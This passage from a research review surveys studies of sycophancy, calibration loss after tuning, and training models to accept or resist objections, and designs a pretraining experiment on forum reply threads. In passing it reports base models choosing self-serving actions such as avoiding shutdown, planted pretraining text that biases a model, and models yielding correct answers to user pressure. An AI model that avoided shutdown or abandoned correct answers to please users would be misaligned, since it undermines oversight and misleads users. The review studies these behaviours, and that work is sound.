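| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Most of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when the opinion came from a named person instead of the user. Without that control, GPT-4o mini would look more sycophantic than Phi-4, because its total shift was larger (0.40 against 0.29). The sizes depend on the method. When the researchers asked for five estimates per question instead of one, the extra shift for Llama 3.2 1B fell from 1.16 to 0.35.

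Atwell and colleagues also checked whether each model's estimates were consistent with each other. They asked the model how likely an outcome was, and how likely a piece of evidence would be with and without that outcome. They then used these answers to calculate what the model should believe after seeing the evidence. The check needs no answer key, so it works for moral questions, although a perfectly consistent model can still be wrong.

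Adding the user's opinion hardly changed GPT-4o mini's average error. The error rose by about 10 points in cases where the model had already moved too far and then moved further towards the user, and fell by about 10 points where it had not moved far enough. Much of this is arithmetic, since raising an estimate that is already too high makes it worse. But the result does show that sycophancy can hide a model's underreaction to evidence, because the model may look more rational when a user happens to push it the right way.

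The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on only 600 cases in which its own estimates had been most consistent. The extra shift for users fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a named person rose from about zero to 0.66. The model had largely learned to treat the user like anyone else rather than to ignore opinions. This fits the rival explanation that later training sets these behaviours. However, the test covers only deference, because the user gives an opinion before the model has an answer to defend.

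### Calibration before and after tuning

Researchers have known since at least 2022 that base models are fairly well calibrated, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed that later training made calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the comparison on newer models, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in points.

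| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

The tuned models were more accurate but much worse calibrated. Most of the calibration loss remained when they were given the base model's plain prompt, so the chat format explains only a small part of it. On a harder test, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2 to 7 points for seven base models and 33 to 66 points for their tuned versions.

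Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also moved the same answer from the user's message to the model's own. This raised the tuned models' confidence in it by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on how the researchers asked. The increase resembles the boost Gemma got from seeing its first answer.

Base models are well calibrated partly because of the loss they train on. If a passage continues in a certain way 57% of the time, the expected loss is

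−[0.57 log p + 0.43 log(1 − p)]

which is lowest when the model gives that continuation a probability of exactly 57%. Later training often has different incentives. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses does better than one that abstains. When Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined the human ratings used in preference tuning, they found a bias against text that expresses uncertainty.

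A base model's good calibration on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to other tasks, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on base models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tried to calibrate five Qwen3 models using confidence scores from their base versions. On every dataset, including maths and trivia, this worked worse than asking the tuned model several times and counting how often its answers agreed.

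Base models are already well calibrated on plain questions, so keeping threads can improve their calibration only a little on those. Any benefit is more likely to appear in their confidence after an objection, which none of these studies measured. The benefit would also have to last through tuning, which raised expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 16 points.

### What threads could teach about confidence

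In reply threads, people hedge their claims ("I think it takes longer, but I've only tried it at 1,500 metres"), become less sure without giving in ("Hm, now I'm not certain"), or answer an objection and keep their claim. Articles probably show fewer of these drops in confidence, because an author who has doubts can revise the text before publishing it.

There is some evidence that models learn how people use hedges online. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) gave trivia questions to GPT-3's base model, davinci, and wrote the opening of its answer. It was right 42% of the time after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". In a popular pretraining corpus, the researchers found that expressions of uncertainty were associated with answers on question-and-answer sites, and expressions of certainty with questions. Davinci may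 have been imitating this pattern. If so, it had learned that hedges tend to come before good answers, rather than learning to hedge when it is unsure. This explanation is untested because the researchers did not change the training data.

A deeper problem with learning calibration from threads is that people often defend wrong claims. Suppose claims that draw an objection are right 57% of the time, but their authors defend them 90% of the time. A model that learns to continue these threads learns to defend claims 90% of the time. It can learn that only 57% are right if the text also shows who was right, as when a Stack Overflow comment includes the error message that proves its point.

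Imitating people is unlikely to be the only cause of models' overconfidence. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that five models overestimated their chance of being right by 20% to 60%, while people about as accurate as the better models were far less overconfident. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) lists as a possible cause that datasets contain many more successful answers than failures or expressions of uncertainty. This would be a reason to keep reply threads, but the paper does not test whether adding failures would help.

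### Whether filters favour confident wording

If vote thresholds removed hedged replies, they could make a corpus sound more certain than the people who wrote it. The closest evidence comes from *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2025), which studied posts in 100 Reddit communities. Each standard deviation increase in the use of words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" lowered a post's odds of scoring in the top quarter by 3%. A post with a 25% chance would drop to about 24.4%. The effect is tiny, and the study covered opening posts, not replies.

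Reddit's AI search feature, which quotes comments in its answers, offers indirect evidence on whether voters prefer confident replies. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) found that the typical comment the feature selected had a higher score than 91% of the comments in its thread. Among direct replies to a post, neither hedging nor certainty detectably affected selection. Although the feature is not a vote filter, it favours high scores so strongly that a marked preference for confident wording among voters should have shown up in its selections.

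A comment's position in the thread affected its selection much more than its wording did. Direct replies made up 92% of the selected comments but only 53% of all comments. A filter that selected comments similarly would mostly remove nested replies, including those in which people become less sure after an objection.

There is even less evidence about quality classifiers. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, cites research showing that such filters favour writing typical of wealthier or more educated groups, and that the quality they measure does not match truthfulness. The guide gives no results on confident wording. DCLM's classifier favours GPT-4's style, so it might give higher scores to an assistant's confident tone, or equally to its disclaimers.

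The link between reply filtering and calibration is therefore conjecture. Its first step, that filtering changes how much confidence the remaining replies express, would be easy to check. A developer could label a few thousand replies as hedged, confident or less sure than the writer's earlier posts, then compare the share of each label before and after each filter.

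## Supplying disagreement after pretraining

Pretraining a large model again is expensive, so a developer who finds that filters removed most reply threads will want to know whether later training can make up for the loss. A developer who kept the threads may worry that later training will erase anything the model learned from them. None of the experiments on these questions varied the reply threads in a corpus, but they show how much a model's response to objections can still change after pretraining, and how easily attempts to improve that response can make it worse.

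### Training a model to resist and to accept

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models argue about trivia questions and then trained three models on the arguments. Each model first answers a question without seeing the other's answer, because otherwise they tend to agree. They then exchange up to four messages. At each turn, a model writes several alternative replies under different instructions. Some instructions are to persuade the other model through logic, emotion or a claim to expertise. Others are to never change its answer, or to assume that the other side is always right. The replies form a tree much like a reply thread, with several replies to the same parent message.

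Each reply gets a score:

score(reply) = correct(reply) + Σ score(replies directly beneath it)

Here correct(reply) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 if not. Suppose the question is whether pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains, and only the first model correctly says it does. In the third message, the first model either holds its position or gives in. If it gives in, the two models agree, and the branch ends with a score of 0. If it holds, the second model writes two versions of the fourth message, one accepting the correction (1) and one refusing it (0), so holding scores 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The tree provides two preference pairs, one in which keeping a right answer is preferred to giving it up and one in which accepting a correction is preferred to refusing it.

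Pairs that reward resistance outnumbered those that reward acceptance, so the researchers dropped some to balance the two. Their data came to 3,554 training examples. They first trained each model briefly on the preferred replies and then used DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they trained other copies on only one kind of pair.

The first number in each cell below is the share of right answers the model kept when the other side argued for a wrong one. The second is the share of good corrections it accepted.

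| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 25% / 66% | 27% / 59% | 55% / 62% |
| Accept only | 21% / 63% | 28% / 57% | 42% / 66% |
| Resist only | 65% / 22% | 55% / 19% | 51% / 14% |
| Balanced | 53% / 59% | 62% / 60% | 80% / 69% |

All three models became much worse at accepting corrections when trained only to resist. This training didn't improve resistance in the largest model, partly because some runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all. Training only to accept had a clear opposite effect only in the 70B model, where results varied a lot between runs. The smaller models hardly changed. Balanced training improved both abilities in the two Llama models, but it made Mistral more resistant and slightly less likely to accept corrections.

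Balanced training also helped when the objection contained no argument. The original 70B model's trivia accuracy fell from 73% to 40% when a user doubted its answer and asked whether it was sure. After balanced training, its accuracy stayed at 73%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then looked for what makes a trained model switch answers. They recorded six features of each exchange, including how confident each side sounded and whether the proposed answer was right. Only two mattered, the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative. A simple statistical model using only these two probabilities predicted with 96% accuracy whether the model would switch.

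The training therefore seems to teach a model to compare two answers using knowledge it already has. Later training could supply this habit if a model lacked it, but not facts the model never learned. If a corpus lost the comments under outdated Stack Overflow answers, the model would not learn from balanced training which of those answers no longer work.

### Where balance is harder to reach

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, applied the same idea to longer arguments. Llama 3.1 8B answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and on safety. It then received three messages arguing for the right answer if it had been wrong, or for a wrong answer if it had been right. For the training data, GPT-4o mini wrote ideal replies that refuted the bad arguments and accepted the good ones. The table gives the regressive and progressive rates after the third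 message.

| Treatment | Academic: regressive | Academic: progressive | Safety: regressive | Safety: progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Prompt urging caution | 94.8% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| Resist-only training | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Balanced training | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

Balanced training produced a gap of 56 points between the two rates on safety questions, but only 16 points on academic questions, where the model still gave up nearly three quarters of its right answers. One likely reason is that a model can often identify the safe option but may have no good way to tell which answer to a hard chemistry question is right. That would fit Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' finding that models switch to whichever answer they already rate as more plausible.

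The safety result needs some caution as well. Training raised the model's accuracy before any persuasion from 72% to 89%, so it also taught the model which options are safe. The higher accuracy left only about 50 wrong answers on which to measure acceptance, although the researchers tried seven kinds of appeal on each.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested separately how models respond to pressure and to evidence. In the pressure test, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. In the evidence test, a model that answered wrongly receives a reference note supporting the right answer. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train four open models to resist pressure, use evidence, or do both.

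In three of the models, training to resist pressure reduced yielding on all four datasets, but in 9 of these 12 cases it also lowered at least one of two measures of how well the model used evidence. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B on fact-checking questions, the model gave in to pressure 32.9 points less often but used the reference note to correct itself 53.7 points less often. The same model improved on both when the questions were about little-known people and things, so the conflict is not inevitable. Training on both goals together worked better, but still failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

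Ma and colleagues suggest that the two behaviours share internal mechanisms. On one dataset, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in each behaviour were the same, and the average shifts in internal activity pointed in similar directions. Some of this similarity may come simply from receiving a reply, because the researchers measured each shift against a conversation with no second message. Comparing against a neutral remark, like the one Huang and Cai use to measure capitulation, would separate the effect of receiving a reply from any shared mechanisms.

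Methods that don't change the weights face a similar conflict. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested anti-sycophancy system prompts on several models and also steered the internal activity of the open ones. Models that moved less towards the user's view also moved less towards a source's view, with a correlation of 0.87 for frontier models and 0.90 for open ones. The prompts mentioned only the user, but models applied them more broadly than intended.

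The size of the conflict between resistance and self-correction may depend partly on test design. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), it varies with how much a model may write before answering. A model with room to reason can treat even an uninformative challenge as a reason to check its work. A test that allows no reasoning before the answer could therefore make resistance and self-correction look more opposed than they are.

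Developers can also train a model against sycophancy without showing it any arguments. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) pairs a plain question with a copy in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer. The model's own answer to the plain question becomes the target for both. Using the model's own answers avoids copying the style and errors of an older model. But because the user's suggestion in these pairs is always wrong, a developer would still have to check whether the trained model accepts correct suggestions.

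### More conversation does not mean more disagreement

Much of the data in open instruction-tuning recipes consists of single questions and answers. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether adding longer conversations helps. Its benchmark presents the same request both alone and at the end of a conversation on a related topic, and a judge model compares the two answers. If a model handles both settings equally well, the judge should prefer the answer given in conversation about half the time.

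After instruction tuning, Olmo 3 7B had a win rate of 30.1%. Further training on 10,000 synthetic conversations raised this to 42.9%, but the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 66.7% to 61.4%. When 10,000 conversations were added during preference tuning instead, the win rate rose from 35.0% to 41.2%, with no loss of knowledge.

Much of the benefit came from the extra chat data rather than the length of the conversations. The instruction-tuned model had a win rate of 41.9% with a mixture of two kinds of synthetic conversation, and still had a win rate of 40.2% when the researchers cut every conversation to a single user message.

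In the main kind of conversation, the user could not dispute the assistant's answers, because GPT-4.1 wrote the user's earlier messages from the final request alone, without seeing those answers. Some of these messages rephrase the request, to imitate a dissatisfied user, and others ask about something related. In the other kind, a model played the user and reacted to the answers, but its role was to amend an instruction, ask for clarification or build on new information, not to tell the assistant that it was wrong.

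These choices reflect how people use assistants. In more than 200 conversations with an earlier model, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues often saw users refine a request or explore a topic. Chat logs may therefore be a poorer source of rebuttals than forums. TurnWise is good evidence that a small amount of multi-turn data helps a model carry on a conversation, but it does not test how the model handles disagreement.

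Adding real arguments may also make a model concede too much. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive dialogues from public collections, as a company might to build a fundraising assistant. In a bargaining game, the model then gave away 83.5% of the money it had to protect, up from 12.4% before fine-tuning. One possible reason is that examples of successful persuasion also show someone being persuaded. A developer who kept only ChangeMyView threads that ended in a delta might run into the same problem.

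### Sycophancy from neutral preference data

Preference tuning can change how a model responds to pushback even if the tuning data contain almost no examples of it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged Olmo 3 7B on 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. They used 11 objections that didn't suggest another answer, such as "Are you sure?" The model gave up 12% of its correct answers before preference tuning and 32% afterwards.

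The roughly 260,000 preference pairs contain no obvious cause of sycophancy. The user corrects a fact in only 11 of them, and in those both answers go along with the request. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) links sycophancy to preference tuning, and one proposed mechanism is that the preferred answers agree with the user more often. Blank and colleagues checked this with a judge model and found agreement in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time.

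The cause seems to be where the answers came from. For about half the pairs, Olmo's developers took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gives in to these objections 13.6% of the time and the tiny one 0.6%. DPO makes a model more like the source of the preferred answers and less like the source of the rejected ones, so Olmo apparently learned the large model's tendency to give in along with its better answers. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of sources, the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in sycophancy.

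This also explains why the effect of preference tuning varies. Tülu 3's original preference data contained answers from a diverse pool of models, and training on it lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the researchers replaced those answers with answers from the same two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%.

Filtering out the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible left the behaviour in place. Blank and colleagues also infer that over 70% of the data could be removed without reducing sycophancy. They trained models on random samples of the Qwen pairs and found that 75,000 were enough to reach the usual level. Much smaller samples had less effect, and 10,000 pairs produced a rate of only 14.3%. They did not test the inference directly by deleting over 70% of the full mix.

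The picture changes when the user names a specific wrong answer.

| Version of Olmo 3 7B | No alternative named | Wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| After preference tuning | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Final model | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen pairs only, with the preference reversed | 0.6% | 81.7% |

When the objection named an alternative answer, the model gave in almost every time even before preference tuning, so the rate could barely rise. Yang and colleagues also used objections that proposed specific answers, which may be why they saw little increase at this stage in the same model family.

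The last row shows that reversing the preference does not solve the problem. That model almost never gives in when the user only expresses doubt, but it usually accepts a wrong answer the user supplies. Its general accuracy also fell from 56% to 39%, partly because the test cut off its wordy answers.

The study challenged only correct answers, so it can't show whether preference tuning also made Olmo better at accepting good corrections. The test also required a one-letter reply to each objection, the kind of restriction that *Room to Reconsider* warns about.

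### How much of pretraining survives

To test whether comments planted on websites could influence a model, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues added short exchanges to its pretraining data. Each exchange favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Before and after instruction tuning on data with no planted text, they measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a text praising the favoured company than to the same text with the names swapped. The table shows how much planted text making up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens raised this preference above that of a model trained without it.

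| Model size (parameters) | Base model | After instruction tuning | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 points | +5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 points | +4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 points | +0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 points | +2.6 points | 14% |

Larger models learned the preference about as well as small ones but lost more of it in instruction tuning. The remaining effects at the two largest sizes are so small that the exact shares retained deserve little weight. With less planted text, the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept around a fifth of the effect. When the planted exchanges had no labels marking the question and the answer, its preference disappeared.

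This suggests that ordinary instruction tuning can erase something a model learned in pretraining without ever contradicting it, so what a model learns from reply threads might be lost too. But a preference for Citroën is a poor stand-in for a general way of handling objections. The preference rests on 40 handwritten exchanges about one pair of companies, while a habit learned from threads would come from millions of arguments on every subject, with support from novels, interviews and other text. That could make the habit more durable.

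Later training may also act much more directly on a habit of conceding or holding firm than on a brand preference. French cars seldom come up in instruction data, but every example shows an assistant responding to a user, which is where such a habit would appear.

Later training may affect a skill differently from a preference. A model that stops correcting itself may still know how, as the experiments with "Wait" suggest, whereas nothing remains of a preference for Citroën once the model stops showing it. Ye and colleagues found that light tuning could not match pretraining on corrections, so some of what pretraining teaches is hard to replace afterwards. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues also stopped after instruction tuning, and their largest model is far smaller than current assistants. The percentages in their table therefore can't be used to estimate how much a large model would retain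 from reply threads after full training.

### Correcting a model that already resists

If reply threads make a base model firmer, a remedy designed for a more compliant model could push it too far. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, offer a measure that can detect this. They ask a yes-or-no question and add a remark that leans one way or the other:

S = log₁₀ [P(yes | user leans towards yes) / P(yes | user leans towards no)]

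A score of 0 means the user's leaning makes no difference. A positive score indicates sycophancy, and a negative one means the model tends to contradict the user. The questions come from debate websites and have no agreed answer, so the measure needs no answer key.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had a slightly contrary average score of −0.06 before the researchers gave it a prompt with worked examples that considered what the answer would be if the user had leaned the other way. With this prompt, it scored −0.08 when the user said something "might" be true, −0.24 for "probably" and −0.37 for "certainly". The model would score −0.37 if, for example, it said yes 30% of the time to users who were certain of yes and 71% of the time to users who were certain of no.

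At the highest level of certainty, Haiku had already scored −0.35 without the prompt, so most of the overcorrection occurred with milder remarks. The same prompt worked very well for Claude Opus 4.6, whose score at the highest level fell from 1.40 to 0.02. An ordinary instruction not to be sycophantic was less reliable. It increased sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout and made both Haiku and Opus more likely to contradict the user.

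Bhalla and Gligorić changed only the prompt, but training can also backfire on a model that already resists pressure. Qwen3-8B was the most resistant model in Ma and colleagues' study, giving up 17.1% of its right answers under pressure. After training to resist pressure, it gave in more often on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. The training pairs came from each model's own earlier behaviour, so a resistant model may have had too few failures to learn from, though the researchers did not test this.

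Before training a model to handle disagreement, a developer should measure how often it already yields to both correct and incorrect objections. A model that rarely yields may need training in accepting corrections, or it may need no extra training.

### What to add, and when

Balanced preference pairs are the best-supported option for a developer who already has a base model. A few thousand can make a large difference, and an answer key lets the developer check both kinds of change. The pairs suit subjects where the model knows enough to recognise the better answer, but they are less suitable for most forum arguments, which have no answer key.

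Before adding examples of disagreement, the developer should test how readily the models that wrote the existing preference data give in to users. If the model that wrote the preferred answers gives in much more readily than the one that wrote the rejected answers, changing the source models may help more than adding examples. Blank and colleagues recommend using models with similar levels of sycophancy, or a varied pool of models.

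Synthetic multi-turn data is worth adding to improve conversation in general. To teach disagreement, the user messages would need to respond to the assistant's actual answers, with some correcting real mistakes and others disputing correct claims.

Reply threads could supply those messages. A developer could take a Stack Overflow answer, a comment with an error message that exposes a mistake in it, and the author's correction, and use them to build a preference pair that ranks accepting the comment above rejecting it. For a mistaken comment, the pair would rank rejecting it higher. The objections would be ones that people really made, and the developer could still check who was right. None of these studies tried this, and the result would still depend on how well the developer judged each comment.

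Restoring threads before pretraining makes the most sense if they teach skills or facts that are hard to add later. Postponing this would mean repeating pretraining, the largest stage of training, to add them. If threads mainly make a model more likely to hold firm or give way, later training can change that with little compute and might override it anyway. Midtraining is a compromise, because a developer can add intact threads to a much smaller run and test the result before committing to a full one.

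A system prompt is the easiest remedy to change or withdraw, so it suits a finished product that needs a quick fix. The developer has to retest it on every new model, since a prompt that stops one model from agreeing too readily can make the next one disagree too often.

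## Designing a comparison that isolates the effect of replies

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes reply threads from a pretraining corpus or restores them, then measures disagreement, self-correction or calibration. Researchers have run similar experiments with other kinds of text, and one of their designs could serve as a template.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about badly behaved AI. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For one model they removed documents about AI, 9.3% of the pretraining corpus, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. In invented dilemmas, the base models then chose between two actions, one of which served the AI's own ends,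 such as avoiding shutdown. The unfiltered model chose that action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. Both models later received the same instruction tuning and DPO.

Most of this design would work for reply threads, but not its error bars, which come from eight wordings of the prompt and don't show how much the results would change with a second training run.

### Five versions of the corpus

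A developer would start from raw threads that still have their parent identifiers and build five versions of the corpus.

| Version | What happens to the pasta thread |
|---|---|
| No replies | Only Dana's opening post stays, and other text fills the space |
| Orphaned replies | All five messages stay, each as a separate document |
| Intact threads | Each message follows its parent |
| Wrong parents | The layout stays, but each reply follows a message from another thread |
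| No concessions | The thread ends with Mei's explanation |

Each pair of versions tests a different explanation.

| Pair | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Orphaned replies and no replies | The effect of the words and facts in the replies |
| Wrong parents and orphaned replies | The effect of conversational layout, with several speakers in one document |
| Intact threads and wrong parents | The effect of seeing an objection with its real answer |
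| Intact threads and no concessions | The effect of seeing people give way |
| Intact threads and no replies | The total effect of keeping threads |

The total effect is what matters for deciding whether to keep threads, but it can't show why they help:

intact − none = (orphaned − none) + (wrong parents − orphaned) + (intact − wrong parents)

Only the last bracket isolates what a model learns from the exchange itself. Without the version that pairs replies with the wrong parent posts, a developer could mistake the benefit of extra text, or of text that looks like a chat, for a benefit of real disagreement.

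If the developer swaps replies at random, Dana's "Fair enough" might end up under a question about bread, and the model could learn that replies have nothing to do with what came before. Intact threads would then look good only because the swapped ones were harmful. The developer would do better to swap replies within a topic, exchanging rebuttals for rebuttals and concessions for concessions. People then give way just as often as in the intact threads, but no longer in response to the argument that persuaded them. If the model trained on replies with the wrong parents still does worse than the one trained on orphaned replies, the mismatches probably did some damage.

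If a model trained on intact threads only tied with one trained on replies attached to the wrong parents, the result would be hard to interpret if the first model had never used the structure of the conversation. *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (2020) reports that small dialogue models trained on shuffled conversations predicted text almost as well as those trained on ordered ones. The developer should therefore check whether the model trained on intact threads predicts an unseen reply better after its real parent than after a wrong one.

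Removing concessions may change too little text to have a measurable effect. If threads make up 3% of 500 billion tokens, as Reddit did in Dolma, they come to 15 billion tokens. Concessions, at about 1% of messages and usually short, would account for at most about 150 million tokens, or 0.03% of the corpus. A sixth version with extra concessions might reveal an effect that removing them would not. When Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI, making up about 1% of the corpus, the rate of selfish choices fell from 45% to 9%, a much larger change than filtering produced. They wrote those documents around the test questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents.

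### What to hold equal

In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on posts from Moltbook, a forum where AI agents write to each other, and its truthfulness score fell from 0.366 to 0.187. A Reddit dataset of the same size caused a similar fall. Without that control, readers could easily have concluded that the score fell because AI agents wrote the posts.

Every model in the comparison should train on the same number of tokens and the same number of unique tokens. Tice and colleagues' filtered corpus had only 453.5 billion unique tokens, so their filtered model also trained on more repeated text. It is better to replace the missing replies with unused documents than to repeat documents, provided the replacements cover the same topics as the replies. Otherwise the model trained without replies may abandon its answers about cooking or programming more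 easily because it had less training text on those subjects.

The developer should also swap each reply only for one of similar length, so that message lengths match. Training code usually packs several short documents into one sequence, so the developer should shuffle orphaned replies across the whole corpus. If they stay in their original order, a rebuttal could end up right after the claim it answers, and the model would see the exchange anyway.

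The developer should run filters before building the versions, because filtering afterwards could remove different messages from each one. Longpre and colleagues found that removing low-quality text made models generate more toxic text, whereas their toxicity filter reduced it. The filler should therefore match the replies in toxicity as well as topic. It should also match them in date, because the same study found that models did worse on test data from a different period than their pretraining data, and that fine-tuning did not fix this.

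Some test questions come from forums. A model trained on intact threads might have seen readers' verdicts on the r/AmITheAsshole posts in ELEPHANT, so the developer has to remove test posts and their replies from every version of the training data.

All later training, including midtraining, must be identical for the models being compared. Huang and Cai measured yielding at 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation to an opposing opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps of instruction data entering midtraining. A small difference in midtraining could therefore affect the results more than the reply threads do.

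### Why the base and tuned models both need testing

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt and ranked sources in much the same order as the models tuned from it. But when the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models they could measure mostly kept their answers, while the released models dropped more than half of the answers they held least firmly.

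If base models hardly ever yield to a bare objection, the test can't show much of an increase in firmness from training on threads. Post-trained models can have the opposite problem. When the objection named a wrong answer, they switched to it 61% to 100% of the time, so some of them could hardly get worse. Testing both base and post-trained models with both kinds of objection makes it more likely that the test will detect a difference.

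Tuning can also reverse a difference. Tice and colleagues trained another model with extra documents about misbehaving AI. As a base model, it made more selfish choices than the unfiltered model (51% against 45%), but after both models received the same tuning, it made fewer. The researchers could find this reversal only by testing the models both before and after tuning, and the base-model results alone would have led them to predict the wrong difference between the finished assistants.

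The effect may depend on the tuning recipe too. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. They found that a model's cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a choice is framed, depended more on its pretraining than on the instruction data. The same two-by-two design, applied to models pretrained with and without threads, would show whether an effect of threads holds across recipes. The thread comparison requires pretraining one model on different corpora, which Itzhak and colleagues considered but called "costly and unrealistic".

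### How many questions

Suppose the model trained without replies has a regressive rate of 50% and the one trained on intact threads has a rate of 45%. The number of questions each model needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. This gives

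n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

Only questions that the model first answers correctly count towards this total, so a model with 60% accuracy must be asked about 2,600 questions. The formula also assumes independent samples, so four objections to the same answer, as in Yang and colleagues' test, don't count as four questions.

Giving both models the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise. If their outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, about 780 shared questions would be enough. But the two models' first answers will be correct on different questions, and the better model may be easily persuaded to change its answer on the questions that only it gets right. To avoid this problem, the developer can use only the questions that both models get right, or write the models' first answers for them, as Huang and Cai do.

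### Why more questions cannot replace more training runs

Each training run starts from random weights and reads its data in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. A researcher who tests two models on enough questions can measure the difference between them very precisely, but that difference could still come from the seeds rather than the corpora.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model ten times, changing only the starting weights. The standard deviation between runs was 0.2 points on HellaSwag (common sense), 0.8 on ARC-Challenge (science) and 2.2 on COPA (cause and effect). COPA has only 100 questions, and its standard deviation would probably be lower if it had more.

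Models with similar average accuracy can answer individual questions differently. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five small model sizes. Accuracy was mostly stable between random seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Small effects are especially unreliable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that a method's average gain was stable across three seeds (+1.9, +1.9 and +1.7 points), while its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. Tuning also adds variation. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), the same tuning increased stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 or 0.66 points, depending on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports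 that scores varied between fine-tuning runs by about twice the sampling error from 1,000 test questions.

There seem to be no published figures on how much regressive change varies between pretraining runs. If the standard deviation is σ and the difference to detect is Δ, each version needs at least this many runs for 80% power, even with unlimited questions:

runs = 2 × (2.80 × σ / Δ)²

| Standard deviation between runs | To detect 5 points | To detect 2 points |
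|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1 | 1 |
| 1 point | 1 | 4 |
| 2 points | 3 | 16 |
| 3 points | 6 | 36 |

With a standard deviation of two points and one run per version, a developer would detect a real five-point difference only about 42% of the time, however many questions the test had. The table gives minimums because it assumes that the developer already knows the standard deviation. Estimating it takes more than one run per version, so three per version is a sensible starting point. The developer should also decide in advance how to handle failed runs. Two of van der Wal and colleagues' 50 runs were outliers with sudden spikes in their training loss.

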